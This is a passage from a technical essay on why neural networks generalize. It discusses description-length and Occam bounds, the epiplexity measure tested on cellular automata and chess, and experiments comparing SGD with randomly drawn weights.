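|---|---|---|
| Training code (a generous guess) | 4 × 10⁸ | 50 megabytes |
| Bits absorbed from the text | 1 × 10¹¹ | 13 gigabytes |
| Weight file at two bytes per weight | 8 × 10¹¹ | 100 gigabytes |
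| Text given the finished network | 2.8 × 10¹² | 350 gigabytes |

The network absorbs about 250 times as many bits as the code contains. That is only about 2 bits per weight, less than the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured in small models. Only about 3% of the bits in the compressed text go into the model. By far the largest share encodes the text that stays unpredictable.

The returns also diminish, since doubling the data multiplies the absorbed bits by only 2^0.72, or 1.65. The trillionth token adds about 0.07 bits to the network, although it takes about 2.8 bits to encode. Extending the formula to the 33 trillion tokens of V4-Pro gives roughly 80 to 160 gigabytes, depending on the fit, compared with a weight file of 865 gigabytes. This estimate extrapolates far from constants that date from 2022 and describe a different architecture and different text.

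These figures are probably too high. The calculation subtracts one code length from another, and each is only an upper bound on the true complexity, so the difference is not itself a bound. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, requential coding. A student network learns from text that a teacher network generates, and the sender transmits only the bits needed to correct the student's predictions to match the teacher's. This gives an explicit code for the student's weights without encoding the randomness of the original text. In their experiments, the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one, though the two mostly ranked datasets in the same order.

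### Turning a short description into a guarantee

A short description also limits how badly a function can do on new data. Fix a code before looking at the data, and let L(h) be the number of bits it takes to write down the function h. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, every function h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

R(h) is the true risk, R̂(h) is the error on the training set, n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

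The proof starts from the fact that, for a single function chosen in advance, the chance that the training error is below the true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Each function h then gets a share, δ · 2^(−L(h)), of the accepted failure probability δ, so that the bound covers all functions at once. If no code word is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to a function's share and solving for t gives the square root in the bound. Functions with shorter code words get larger shares, so their guarantees are tighter.

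Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and δ is 0.05. If its function takes 10,000 bits to write down, the bound on its error is 26%. A sharper version without the square root, which applies to functions with no training errors, gives 14%. At 166,000 bits, the minimum for random labels, the bound is above 100%. It is also above 100% if one writes down the small Inception network's 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each. The bound is therefore informative only if one can find a short enough way to write the function down.

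McAllester's theorem has much the same form, but it replaces 2^(−L(h)) with the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the data. A network can therefore get a good guarantee even if no single function that fits is especially likely.

In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues published the first bounds for language models that were better than random guessing, covering models of up to 849 million weights. They restricted training to a small number of adjustable directions, so the result took few bits to write down. Larger models got better bounds, but the bounds applied to the compressed models, which wrote poor text.

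In a second paper that year, Lotfi and colleagues counted each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This makes n far larger, so milder compression is enough, and they got meaningful bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model that people used in practice. In exchange, the guarantee is narrower. It covers new next tokens after passages from the training text, but not entirely new documents.

A rough calculation shows how much the larger n helps. V4-Pro's file contains about 0.21 bits per training token, so the square root is about 0.27 even without further compression. The range of the loss is about 20 bits if we mix a little uniform guessing into the predictions. Multiplying the two guarantees that V4-Pro's loss on such tokens exceeds its training loss by at most 5.5 bits. This bound is loose, but for comparison, random guessing has a loss of 17 bits.

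If developers always train on about 20 tokens per weight, this simple bound doesn't improve as models grow, because the ratio of weights to tokens stays the same. Finzi and colleagues derived a bound that does improve in a 2025 paper on compute-optimal models. Their bound also depends on how much the loss varies from token to token and how much accuracy the model loses when its weights are rounded. Both decrease as models grow, so the bound guarantees a smaller generalization gap for larger models.

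### Regret and the generalization gap

Prequential code lengths don't fit directly into this bound, because the receiver needs the training images to decode the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by studying the prequential regret, which is the absorbed bits measured with the final loss on the training set. The paper proves that the average regret is at least the average number of bits needed to pick out the trained weights from all those that the same images with other labels could have produced. The proof assumes that the network nearly fits its training set and that many different labelings would lead to the same weights. Nobody can check the second condition directly for a real network.

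They then trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay, dropout and seed. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with the two gaps. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation between regret and the generalization gap across 99 networks was also above 0.9. Three of those networks had negative regret because strong weight decay had kept them from fitting even a quarter of their training labels.

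The regret and the generalization gap are calculated in similar ways, which makes their high correlation less surprising. To calculate the regret, one adds up the losses on blocks of images that the network hasn't trained on yet, then subtracts the loss on images it has. The generalization gap is the loss on new images minus the loss on training images. The losses on the last blocks come from networks that have already trained on most of the data, so they measure nearly the same thing as the test loss. The regret is still useful because one can compute it without a separate test set, but its correlation with the gap isn't independent evidence that short descriptions cause generalization.

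The theorem that derives a guarantee from regret doesn't fill this gap. Yang and colleagues' inequality includes a term for the information needed to specify how the examples were split into training and test sets. This term is so large that the inequality would hold even if the regret were zero and the network got every test example wrong. They also haven't tried the method on transformers or language.

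### Small weights and short programs

Most training recipes include weight decay, which penalizes large weights and often improves generalization. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one kind of network, keeping the weights small amounts to keeping the program short.

The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block again and again and adds a position to its working memory on each pass. Unlike an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers, it can run any program. Every weight θᵢ is a whole multiple of a fixed step s and can't exceed a fixed maximum. For a function f,

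min Σ |θᵢ|ᵖ / sᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The minimum is over all such networks that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. With p = 2, the left side is the sum of squared weights that weight decay usually penalizes, in units of the smallest nonzero weight.

Because each weight has only a few possible values, most of the information is in which weights are nonzero. If k of them are nonzero, it takes about log₂ k bits to state the position of each, so a program of about k log₂ k bits can describe the network and run it. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores its n bits in the pattern of nonzero entries in a square grid of weights. A large, sparse grid has so many possible patterns that about n/log₂ n nonzero entries are enough in the limit. A small circuit reads the program out, and the rest of the network runs it.

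The grid in the proof approaches the limit of n/log₂ n weights only for very large programs. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights, but the grid needs about 375,000. At 10¹¹ bits, the estimate for a trillion tokens, the grid still needs about 2.3 times as many weights as the formula gives.

Musat also shows that, in the same limit, the weights that minimize the training loss plus a weight penalty compress the data about as well as the best two-part code, provided the strength of the penalty increases with the logarithm of the code length. This result applies only to the optimal weights, and Musat does not address whether training reaches them.

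Random weights don't behave the same way. Musat considers looped networks whose weights are each drawn independently. As the networks get wider, either almost none of them have a small norm, or almost all of them never output anything. So the theorem doesn't imply the simplicity bias that Valle Pérez, Mingard and colleagues found by drawing weights at random, and that bias may not exist in the same form in looped networks.

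### Short in which language?

Anyone can design a programming language in which a highly irregular function is a one-letter command. K(x) can differ between two languages by up to the length of a translator between them. A 20-kilobyte translator is negligible next to the 10¹¹ bits absorbed from a trillion tokens, but it is about as long as all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The choice of programming language can also matter for a large language model if two candidate functions agree on nearly all text and their descriptions differ by only a few bits.

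Musat calls this the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, and cites a proposal by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland to measure program length relative to all the information available beforehand. That rules out some contrived languages, because a command for an irregular function only counts as short if the function was already known.

The generalization bound still holds despite the objection, because it applies to any code that someone fixes before seeing the data. A silly code gives a valid but useless bound. The bound therefore can't be what makes simplicity special. It would work just as well with a code that gave the shortest codewords to irregular functions, if the world happened to be irregular in that way. The success of ordinary codes on real data is a fact about the world that the theorem doesn't explain.

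In prequential coding, the architecture and the optimizer take the place of the programming language. Blier and Ollivier got a noticeably shorter code from the same basic convolutional network after adding batch normalization and altered copies of the images. So the compression account can't replace the architecture and optimizer accounts, because the architecture and optimizer determine which data count as compressible.

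### Simple, or just quickly learned?

The claim that networks generalize because they find short descriptions is nearly circular if prequential coding measures the length. The code is short when the network predicts each new block of data well from the earlier ones, and predicting new examples well is what generalization means. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) presents the link as an intuition that simple models generalize better, so their prediction error falls quickly. But if simplicity is also measured by how quickly error falls, the explanation only restates the measurement. Donoway and colleagues are careful to define the information absorbed only relative to a learning algorithm.

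The worked estimate has the same problem. Suppose a worse optimizer needs twice as many tokens to bring the reducible loss down to any given level. That doubles D₀, so the formula gives 2^0.28, or 1.21, times as many absorbed bits from the same trillion tokens, even though the model's predictions are worse. Some of the 13 gigabytes must therefore reflect slow learning.

The account still has testable content. Networks that can fit random labels might have been unable to encode real labels in fewer bits than writing them out takes, but Blier and Ollivier showed that they can. Lotfi's bounds also use the length of an actual file, which doesn't depend on how quickly the model learned. And a prequential length can be tested by using it to predict something else, such as which of two features a network will rely on, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) does.

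### Does training find the short model?

Even if a bound holds for functions with short descriptions, gradient descent may not find one. One remedy is to train for short descriptions directly. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed training objectives for transformers whose best solution, as the allowed time and memory grow, compresses any dataset as well as the best two-part code, up to a constant. One of these objectives is differentiable, so ordinary optimizers can train on it. It encourages the weights to cluster around a few shared values, so they take fewer bits to transmit.

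They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. After training the transformers, they tested them on longer strings than those seen in training. For comparison, they also used a compiler to set a transformer's weights directly, so they knew that a short solution existed.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
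|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Written by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The right solution, the handwritten network, did score far better on the objective. But training from random weights produced a network whose description was about 3,200 times longer and which generalized barely better than one trained with the ordinary loss. The optimizer failed in the same way in a simpler test, where a two-layer network only had to copy its input. The distribution should have had several narrow peaks, one for each shared value, but it collapsed into a single peak.

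This is only one kind of objective on two small tasks, and it belongs to the same variational family that gave Blier and Ollivier poor results on photographs. A better optimizer might do much better. But ordinary training, which has no term for description length, compressed the CIFAR-10 labels well, and better than training that minimized description length directly. Networks probably reach short descriptions of photographs without explicitly searching for them. The most likely causes are the architecture's bias and the order in which the optimizer learns.

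## The case that computation itself creates structure to learn

DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in 2018, learned to play chess at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. It started with the rules and a network with random weights, then trained the network on games it played against itself. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, yet the finished network has tens of millions of weights. Because training used no outside data, the Kolmogorov complexity of those weights is at most roughly the length of the code plus the random seed, even after thousands of processor-hours of self-play.

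Minimax, an even simpler program, would play better. It follows every legal move and reply to the end of the game, then picks the move that guarantees the best result. It needs no weights, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no computer could finish the search from the opening position. AlphaZero's network evaluates a position in a fraction of a second. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on program length.

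Mathematics raises the same problem. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* describes a program that lists every possible string and keeps those accepted by Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Given unlimited time, this short program would find every theorem that Lean can check. So all that mathematics has hardly any structure as measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

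### Putting a time limit on the model

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that takes running time into account. It uses the two-part code, which states a model and then the data given the model, but only allows models that run within a time budget T:

P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], among programs that run within time T

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

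X is a whole dataset drawn at random from some source, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over possible datasets. The program must be able to calculate the probability of any dataset and to generate new ones, each within the time budget. S_T is the epiplexity, the length of the best model. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random under that model.

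A made-up example shows how the budget changes the answer. Suppose three programs can model a dataset of 100,000 bits:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits left to encode | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 | A second |
| Many approximate rules | 50,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 | An hour |
| The exact rule | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | A year |

With a time budget of one second, the data look like noise and their epiplexity is 100 bits. For the same data, epiplexity rises to 50,000 bits with an hour, then falls to 1,000 bits with a year.

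Random noise has low epiplexity at any compute budget, because the best model is uniform guessing, which takes only a few bits to describe. A string that repeats 01 has low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy. Natural text has a lot of both, since a model can learn much about it but can't predict it exactly.

Pseudorandom generators show most clearly how computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a string of, say, a million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of that string is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the input length) can reliably tell its output from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for models limited to polynomial time, a secure generator's output has a time-bounded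 entropy of nearly a million bits and almost no epiplexity. A model that could compress the output noticeably could also tell the output from coin flips, so the generator would not be secure. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but much of cryptography assumes they do.

A fixed procedure can create much information in this sense only if it is hard to undo. If a short, fast program can undo the procedure, a model can find the probability of an output by recovering the input and using the input's probability. The total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy then rises by at most about the length of that program. With unlimited time, no procedure is hard to undo, because one can always try every input.

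In 1988, Charles Bennett proposed a related measure, the "logical depth" of a string, which is the number of steps a nearly shortest program needs to produce it. Finzi and colleagues define their measure for random sources instead of single strings. With a time limit, the obvious version for single strings is useless because a short interpreter with a timer could serve as the "model" for every string, leaving everything specific to the string in the data part.

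### Three cellular automata

Pseudorandom generators create noise, but AlphaZero learned something useful. Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to look for procedures that create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

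They trained transformers to read a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They did this for three rules and estimated the two quantities for 100 million tokens of output:

| Rule | Next value of a cell | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Fell quickly, then stayed flat | Low | Low |
| 30 | The opposite of its left neighbour if the cell or its right neighbour is 1, otherwise the same as its left neighbour | Did not fall | Almost none | Maximal |
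| 54 | The opposite of its old value if either neighbour is 1, otherwise its old value | Kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

Only two of the eight bits in rule 30's table differ from each of the other two tables, so the lengths of the generating programs can't explain these differences. Rule 15 just moves the row one place to the right and flips every bit. After 48 steps the flips cancel, leaving a shifted copy of the original row. Rule 30 scrambles the row. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and interact when they collide, and a network can learn these patterns one by one.

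But these results depend heavily on using transformers. Running a rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 table lookups. An ordinary program of a few lines could therefore predict the whole test set exactly with about 5 billion lookups, while a transformer with a million weights does about 200 trillion operations on the same data. The definition takes the minimum over all programs within the time budget, so all three rules should have very little epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy. Training the transformers didn't find the short program, even though it was well within the time budget.

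Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture and learning algorithm among their sources of error, though they expect the errors to be small in most cases. For rules 30 and 54, error accounts for almost all of the measured value. Finzi and colleagues also mention in passing that the definition could be restricted to models that a given optimizer can reach with a given architecture. The experiment makes sense under that definition, but epiplexity then depends on the learner as well as the data.

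*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) argues that a model given only the prices from a simulated market may have to learn a lot about crises. If the model also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can collapse.

At least one method can find the short program behind rule 30. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) presents a search engine for short programs that reproduce a sequence and correctly predict its continuation. For the centre column of rule 30, it found a program of 74.5 bits that outputs the first 500 values. Trying every program of that length would take about 3 × 10²² attempts, which the engine avoids by using built-in knowledge about how programs work. Silva also proves that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), any polynomial-time method has families of sequences whose short, fast programs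 it almost always misses. So every practical learner will sometimes mistake a simple rule for noise or complicated structure, but which rules it misses depends on the learner.

### Learning to infer what the generator deleted

With the three automata, the model and the generator had the same task of getting from the first row to the last. Finzi and colleagues also created data that required the model to do something the generator never does. They compare this to a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues.

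In the first version, the generator draws a random row of 32 cells, runs rule 30 for four steps, and deletes the first h cells of the starting row. The model sees the rest of the starting row and predicts the final one. If h = 5, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible starting rows. A model could run the rule on all 32 and discard those that disagree with the final row as its cells appear. The loss settled at h bits per row, the theoretical minimum, and the compute needed to get there grew exponentially with h. Both results are what this strategy would produce, though they don't prove that the networks used it. The measured epiplexity also rose with h.

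The second version uses a table that gives the probabilities of the next symbol after each of eight symbols. The generator draws a random table, uses it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols, and hides h of the table's eight rows from the model. With no rows hidden, the model only needs to look up the right row, and with all eight hidden, it has to estimate the probabilities by counting which symbols have followed which so far. Values of h in between require both skills, and the measured epiplexity was higher there than at either extreme. The final loss matched the best that a model using both skills could achieve. During training, the networks learned to look up rows before they learned to count, even though the generator does no counting.

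Finzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that there is no general limit on how far the epiplexity of data can exceed the length of the program that generated them, even if the model is allowed to run longer than the generator. The two experiments are better evidence for this conjecture than the three automata, because in the experiments the model's task is harder than the generator's.

### When the short rule comes within reach

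In the made-up example, epiplexity fell once the budget was large enough for the exact rule. Finzi and colleagues saw the same kind of drop with rule 54, this time over 64 steps. They compared "looped" models, which write out the row after every four steps, with models that predict the final row directly.

With less compute, the direct models did better. As their compute grew, they gave shorter two-part codes and their epiplexity rose, probably because they were learning more of the travelling patterns and what happens when these collide. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the looped models suddenly did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. These models had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it. Writing out only two, four or eight intermediate stages gave no advantage over direct prediction.

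The looped models' training data included the intermediate rows, where the rule is much easier to see, but the models still needed a lot of compute to learn it. The experiment also shows that a network can be more complex than the process that produced its data simply because the network takes shortcuts.

Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. Minimax is a short rule but takes too long to run, so the network uses patterns stored in its weights instead. They don't estimate the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games or network, so their explanation rests on the analogy with small automata.

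Finzi and colleagues also tried to define emergence using epiplexity. Their definition compares two observers, one with far more computing time than the other. A process is "epiplexity-emergent" if both need models of about the same length to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs a longer model to predict many steps, and the gap widens as the system grows. Their main candidate is Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which simple rules produce blocks, oscillators and moving "gliders". An observer without time to simulate every step would have to learn these objects and how they collide, and larger boards allow more kinds of object. But nobody has proved that the Game of Life meets the definition, and they think a proof would be difficult because small changes to the rules can destroy this behaviour.

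Chaotic systems create both noise and structure. The Lorenz equations, a simple system from the study of weather, lose about 1.44 bits of information about the starting state in each characteristic unit of time. After 30 units, they have lost about 43 bits, more than the 30 bits of starting data that Finzi and colleagues gave their model. The model's loss was almost the same with and without the starting state, so it couldn't predict individual paths. But it learned the butterfly-shaped distribution that the paths settle into, which isn't obvious from the equations.

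### Board first or moves first

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the order of the data, except for a small constant. Describing x and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y. But the order can matter a great deal for a learner with limited time. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, a model only has to multiply to predict the product, but if the product comes first, the model has to factor it to predict the primes.

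Finzi and colleagues tested this with chess games from the website Lichess. They trained some models on the moves of each game followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Updating a board move by move is routine, but predicting a game's moves from its final position requires inferring how that position could have arisen. With enough compute, the position-first order gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With little compute the two orders did not differ, probably because small models learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

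Finzi and colleagues then trained one model of each kind, with 10 million weights, on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. On chess puzzles, the two models were about equally accurate. On position evaluation, where the model sorts positions into nine classes from clearly lost to clearly won, the board-first model was significantly more accurate. They conclude that it had learned more about positions.

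The format of the tests could also explain this result. Each evaluation example begins with a board, as in the board-first training data, while the moves-first model was trained only on boards that came after the moves leading to them. The puzzles consist of moves, which should favour the moves-first model, and on these the board-first model only matched it. Testing both models on the same positions in both formats would help separate the two explanations.

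### Text, chess and photographs

Finzi and colleagues used the same method to estimate the epiplexity of natural data. They trained models of up to 160 million weights on web text, chess games and CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. At a compute budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess, then the pictures. The pictures contained the most total information, but over 99% of it was random to the model, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels.

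These estimates use requential coding, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe in full. Suppose a student network gives heads a probability of 50% and a teacher network gives it 90%. Sending the student one particular flip from the teacher takes 1 bit. But if the student only needs some flip with the teacher's odds, the sender and receiver can generate the same list of flips from the student, using a shared seed, and the sender transmits the position of the one to train on. In large batches this takes about 0.53 bits per flip, because the other 0.47 bits only specify which way a particular flip landed. The total over all training steps is approximately

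Σ KL(teacher ‖ student)

where KL is the number of extra bits per step that one would need to encode the teacher's samples using the student's probabilities. This total also counts anything the student learned and later forgot. For language models trained with the usual ratio of data to weights, it comes to about 1 bit per weight. At equal loss, larger models took fewer bits to describe than smaller ones.

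For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues use the loss-curve formula that gave about 10¹¹ bits for a trillion tokens of text. Putting their constants for other kinds of data into that formula gives these estimates for a trillion tokens and unlimited compute:

| Data | Epiplexity in bits | Share of all information |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 billion | 3.3% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 5 billion | 0.15% |
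| Images as 32 × 32 codes | 14 billion | 0.3% |
| Video as 16 × 16 codes per frame | 7.5 billion | 0.45% |

In the third and fourth rows, a separately trained network has replaced small image patches with codes from a fixed list. This nearly triples the epiplexity of 32 × 32 images, so the figure for "images" depends heavily on how they are tokenized. Text also has an advantage in this table because a text token usually covers several characters, while a raw image token is a single pixel value. Text still came first in the smaller experiment, where each text token was one character. But those models read greyscale images as a single line of 1,024 pixels, and a network designed for images might have learned more from them.

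The theory guarantees much less than these estimates suggest. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources of n-bit data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. For a trillion bits, log₂ n is only about 40. The proof shows by counting that such sources exist but doesn't identify one, so the claim that text contains billions of bits of structure rests only on the measurements. A much shorter model of text could exist, perhaps one that simulates the physical world from its basic laws, but no real computer could run it.

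### Does more structure mean better transfer?

If epiplexity measures what a model has learned, data with higher epiplexity might prepare a model better for new tasks. Finzi and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed, because the structure the model learns may be irrelevant to the task. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the link largely untested and try to test it in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

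They trained a separate language model of 124 million weights on each of the five largest parts of The Pile, then tested all five models on seven tasks without further training. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy, but with only five points this is barely significant (p = 0.05). They also built a method that keeps choosing the kinds of text expected to add the most epiplexity. These are the average accuracies on ten tasks, using a more balanced collection of text:

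| Model size | No selection | ADO, an earlier selection method | Selection by epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The gains are small, and they come from a stand-in for epiplexity because computing epiplexity itself during training is impractical. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither prequential nor requential coding naturally gives a signal that takes little compute and that gradient descent can use on each batch.

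Su and colleagues' second experiment is closer to AlphaZero. One copy of GPT-2 generated text, another learned from it, and the generator was rewarded for raising the epiplexity of the learner's data. After further training on a set of language tasks, the learner scored 76.7 on average, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But the learner also scored 76.0 with text from a generator that never changed, and 75.9 and 76.3 when the generator was trained with two other rewards. The epiplexity reward did keep the text reasonably natural, while the text became repetitive under one of the other rewards and drifted towards noise under the other.

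When both networks started from random weights, this training made essentially no difference to the score. The learner's gains from the synthetic text seem to have depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing. AlphaZero also started from random weights but became superhuman.

Self-play between language models has had mixed results too. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured epiplexity while one model invented tasks and another solved them. The amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising steadily, and it rose and then fell as the solver got larger. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that a closed loop, where a language model learns only from signals it generates itself, can't add information, and that training eventually just teaches the model to copy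 itself. In AlphaZero's loop, the rules of chess determine who won each game, whatever the network predicted. A language model that learns only from its own judgements has no such check, which may be why it stops improving.

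## Would randomly chosen weights generalize as well as trained ones?

The guess and check procedure gives every weight in a network a random value, and redraws all the weights until the network gets every training example right. That network is then tested on new examples. The procedure uses no gradients, so any bias it has comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random values. People who credit generalization to the architecture and people who credit it to the optimizer should therefore expect different test results.

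The volume hypothesis claims that most of the weight settings that fit the training data, measured by volume, also generalize well. One test is to compare SGD with guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data. If guess and check generalizes as well as SGD, then SGD is mainly a faster way to find weights of a common kind. If it does much worse, SGD must be finding unusual weights.

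### Why a common function needs few examples

Suppose random weights compute the true function with probability p. Drawing that function takes 1/p attempts on average, just as rolling a six on a die takes six rolls. If the labels contain no errors, the true function fits every training set, so guess and check stops there at the latest. But it may stop earlier, at a wrong function that fits the examples by luck.

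McAllester's theorem limits this risk, and a simpler calculation shows how it depends on p. If a function counts as bad when it is wrong on at least 10% of inputs, the bad functions that still fit n random examples have, on average, a total prior probability of at most 0.9^n. All the functions that fit have a total of at least p, because the true one is among them. So the chance of ending up with a bad function is at most

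0.9^n / p

If p is one in a million, 160 examples bring this down to 5%. If p is one in a trillion, it takes 291. Making the true function a million times rarer makes the search a million times longer but requires only 131 more examples.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace this argument to two papers from 2024 and describe guess and check as choosing from an effective class of about 1/p functions, however many weights the network has. But for real tasks, p is unknown and may be too small for the guarantee to be useful.

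Finding weights that fit the training data by random draws quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A network with no bias toward any particular labeling fits 32 yes-or-no labels about once in 4 billion draws, and 600 labels from ten classes once in 10^600. Researchers have therefore had to use tiny training sets or estimate the result without making the draws.

### Do SGD and random sampling find the same functions?

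In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, stopping as soon as it fitted all 10,000 training images. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible lists of answers as a separate function. They repeated this from a million random starts and estimated how likely training was to produce each function by counting how often it came up.

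Bayesian sampling means drawing from a prior and keeping only the draws that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues approximated it by taking a million samples with a Gaussian process, a formula that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the results under each method. Their frequencies under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for several other optimizers, for convolutional networks that sorted pictures of clothing, and for an LSTM that rated film reviews. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias.

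Some of this agreement is to be expected. A network that is right 98% of the time makes about two mistakes on 100 images, and Mingard and colleagues found that some images were much easier to get wrong than others. Any two methods with this accuracy that have trouble with the same images will produce many of the same lists.

The agreement also weakened when the data were noisy. When 20% of the training images had random labels, the error was 5.8% with sampling and 13.4% with training. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the sampling results but only 24.3% of the training results. The trained networks did worse because they mostly computed functions that sampling almost never produced.

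The optimizer's settings had smaller effects. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, and these changes are small compared with the 50% error of random guessing.

### Drawing the weights for real

In 2022, Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* and ran guess and check directly on LeNet, a small convolutional network. They drew each of its more than 10,000 weights uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to tell apart two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs after seeing 2 to 32 examples. It can fit the training examples and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the networks found by guess and check were about as accurate on new images as those trained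 with SGD.

In this comparison, Chiang and colleagues included only networks with similar losses, after rescaling the weights to make the losses comparable. Networks that classify every training example correctly can still differ in loss, because a wider margin gives a lower loss. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides on the paper, Chiang concedes that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most networks found by guess and check have higher losses.

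Peleg and Hein (2024) found another problem in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNet networks that correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. But those starting weights are unusually large for SGD. They produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD effectively stops with narrow margins.

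SGD reached 96.3% with a standard initialization, which scales the weights to the size of each layer. Guess and check didn't improve with this initialization, because doubling all the weights in one layer of this kind of ReLU network doubles the network's outputs without changing its answers.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training images, but SGD improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for very small training sets, because better weights existed and random draws rarely found them.

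They then changed the size of the network. Widening it improved SGD's results but made little difference to guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers worsened the results of guess and check and either worsened SGD's or left them unchanged, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They limit this conclusion to small training sets, since deep networks do well with enough data.

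Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about depth, at least for matrix factorization, where the model is a product of matrices like the linear network VUx. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, they proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider and better as the number of matrices grows.

### Larger training sets

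With 32 examples or fewer, the data rule out relatively few functions. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Entao Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from molecular simulation to study larger training sets. In physics, the Boltzmann entropy of a state is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that produce it. The paper defines the entropy of a network state as the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy.

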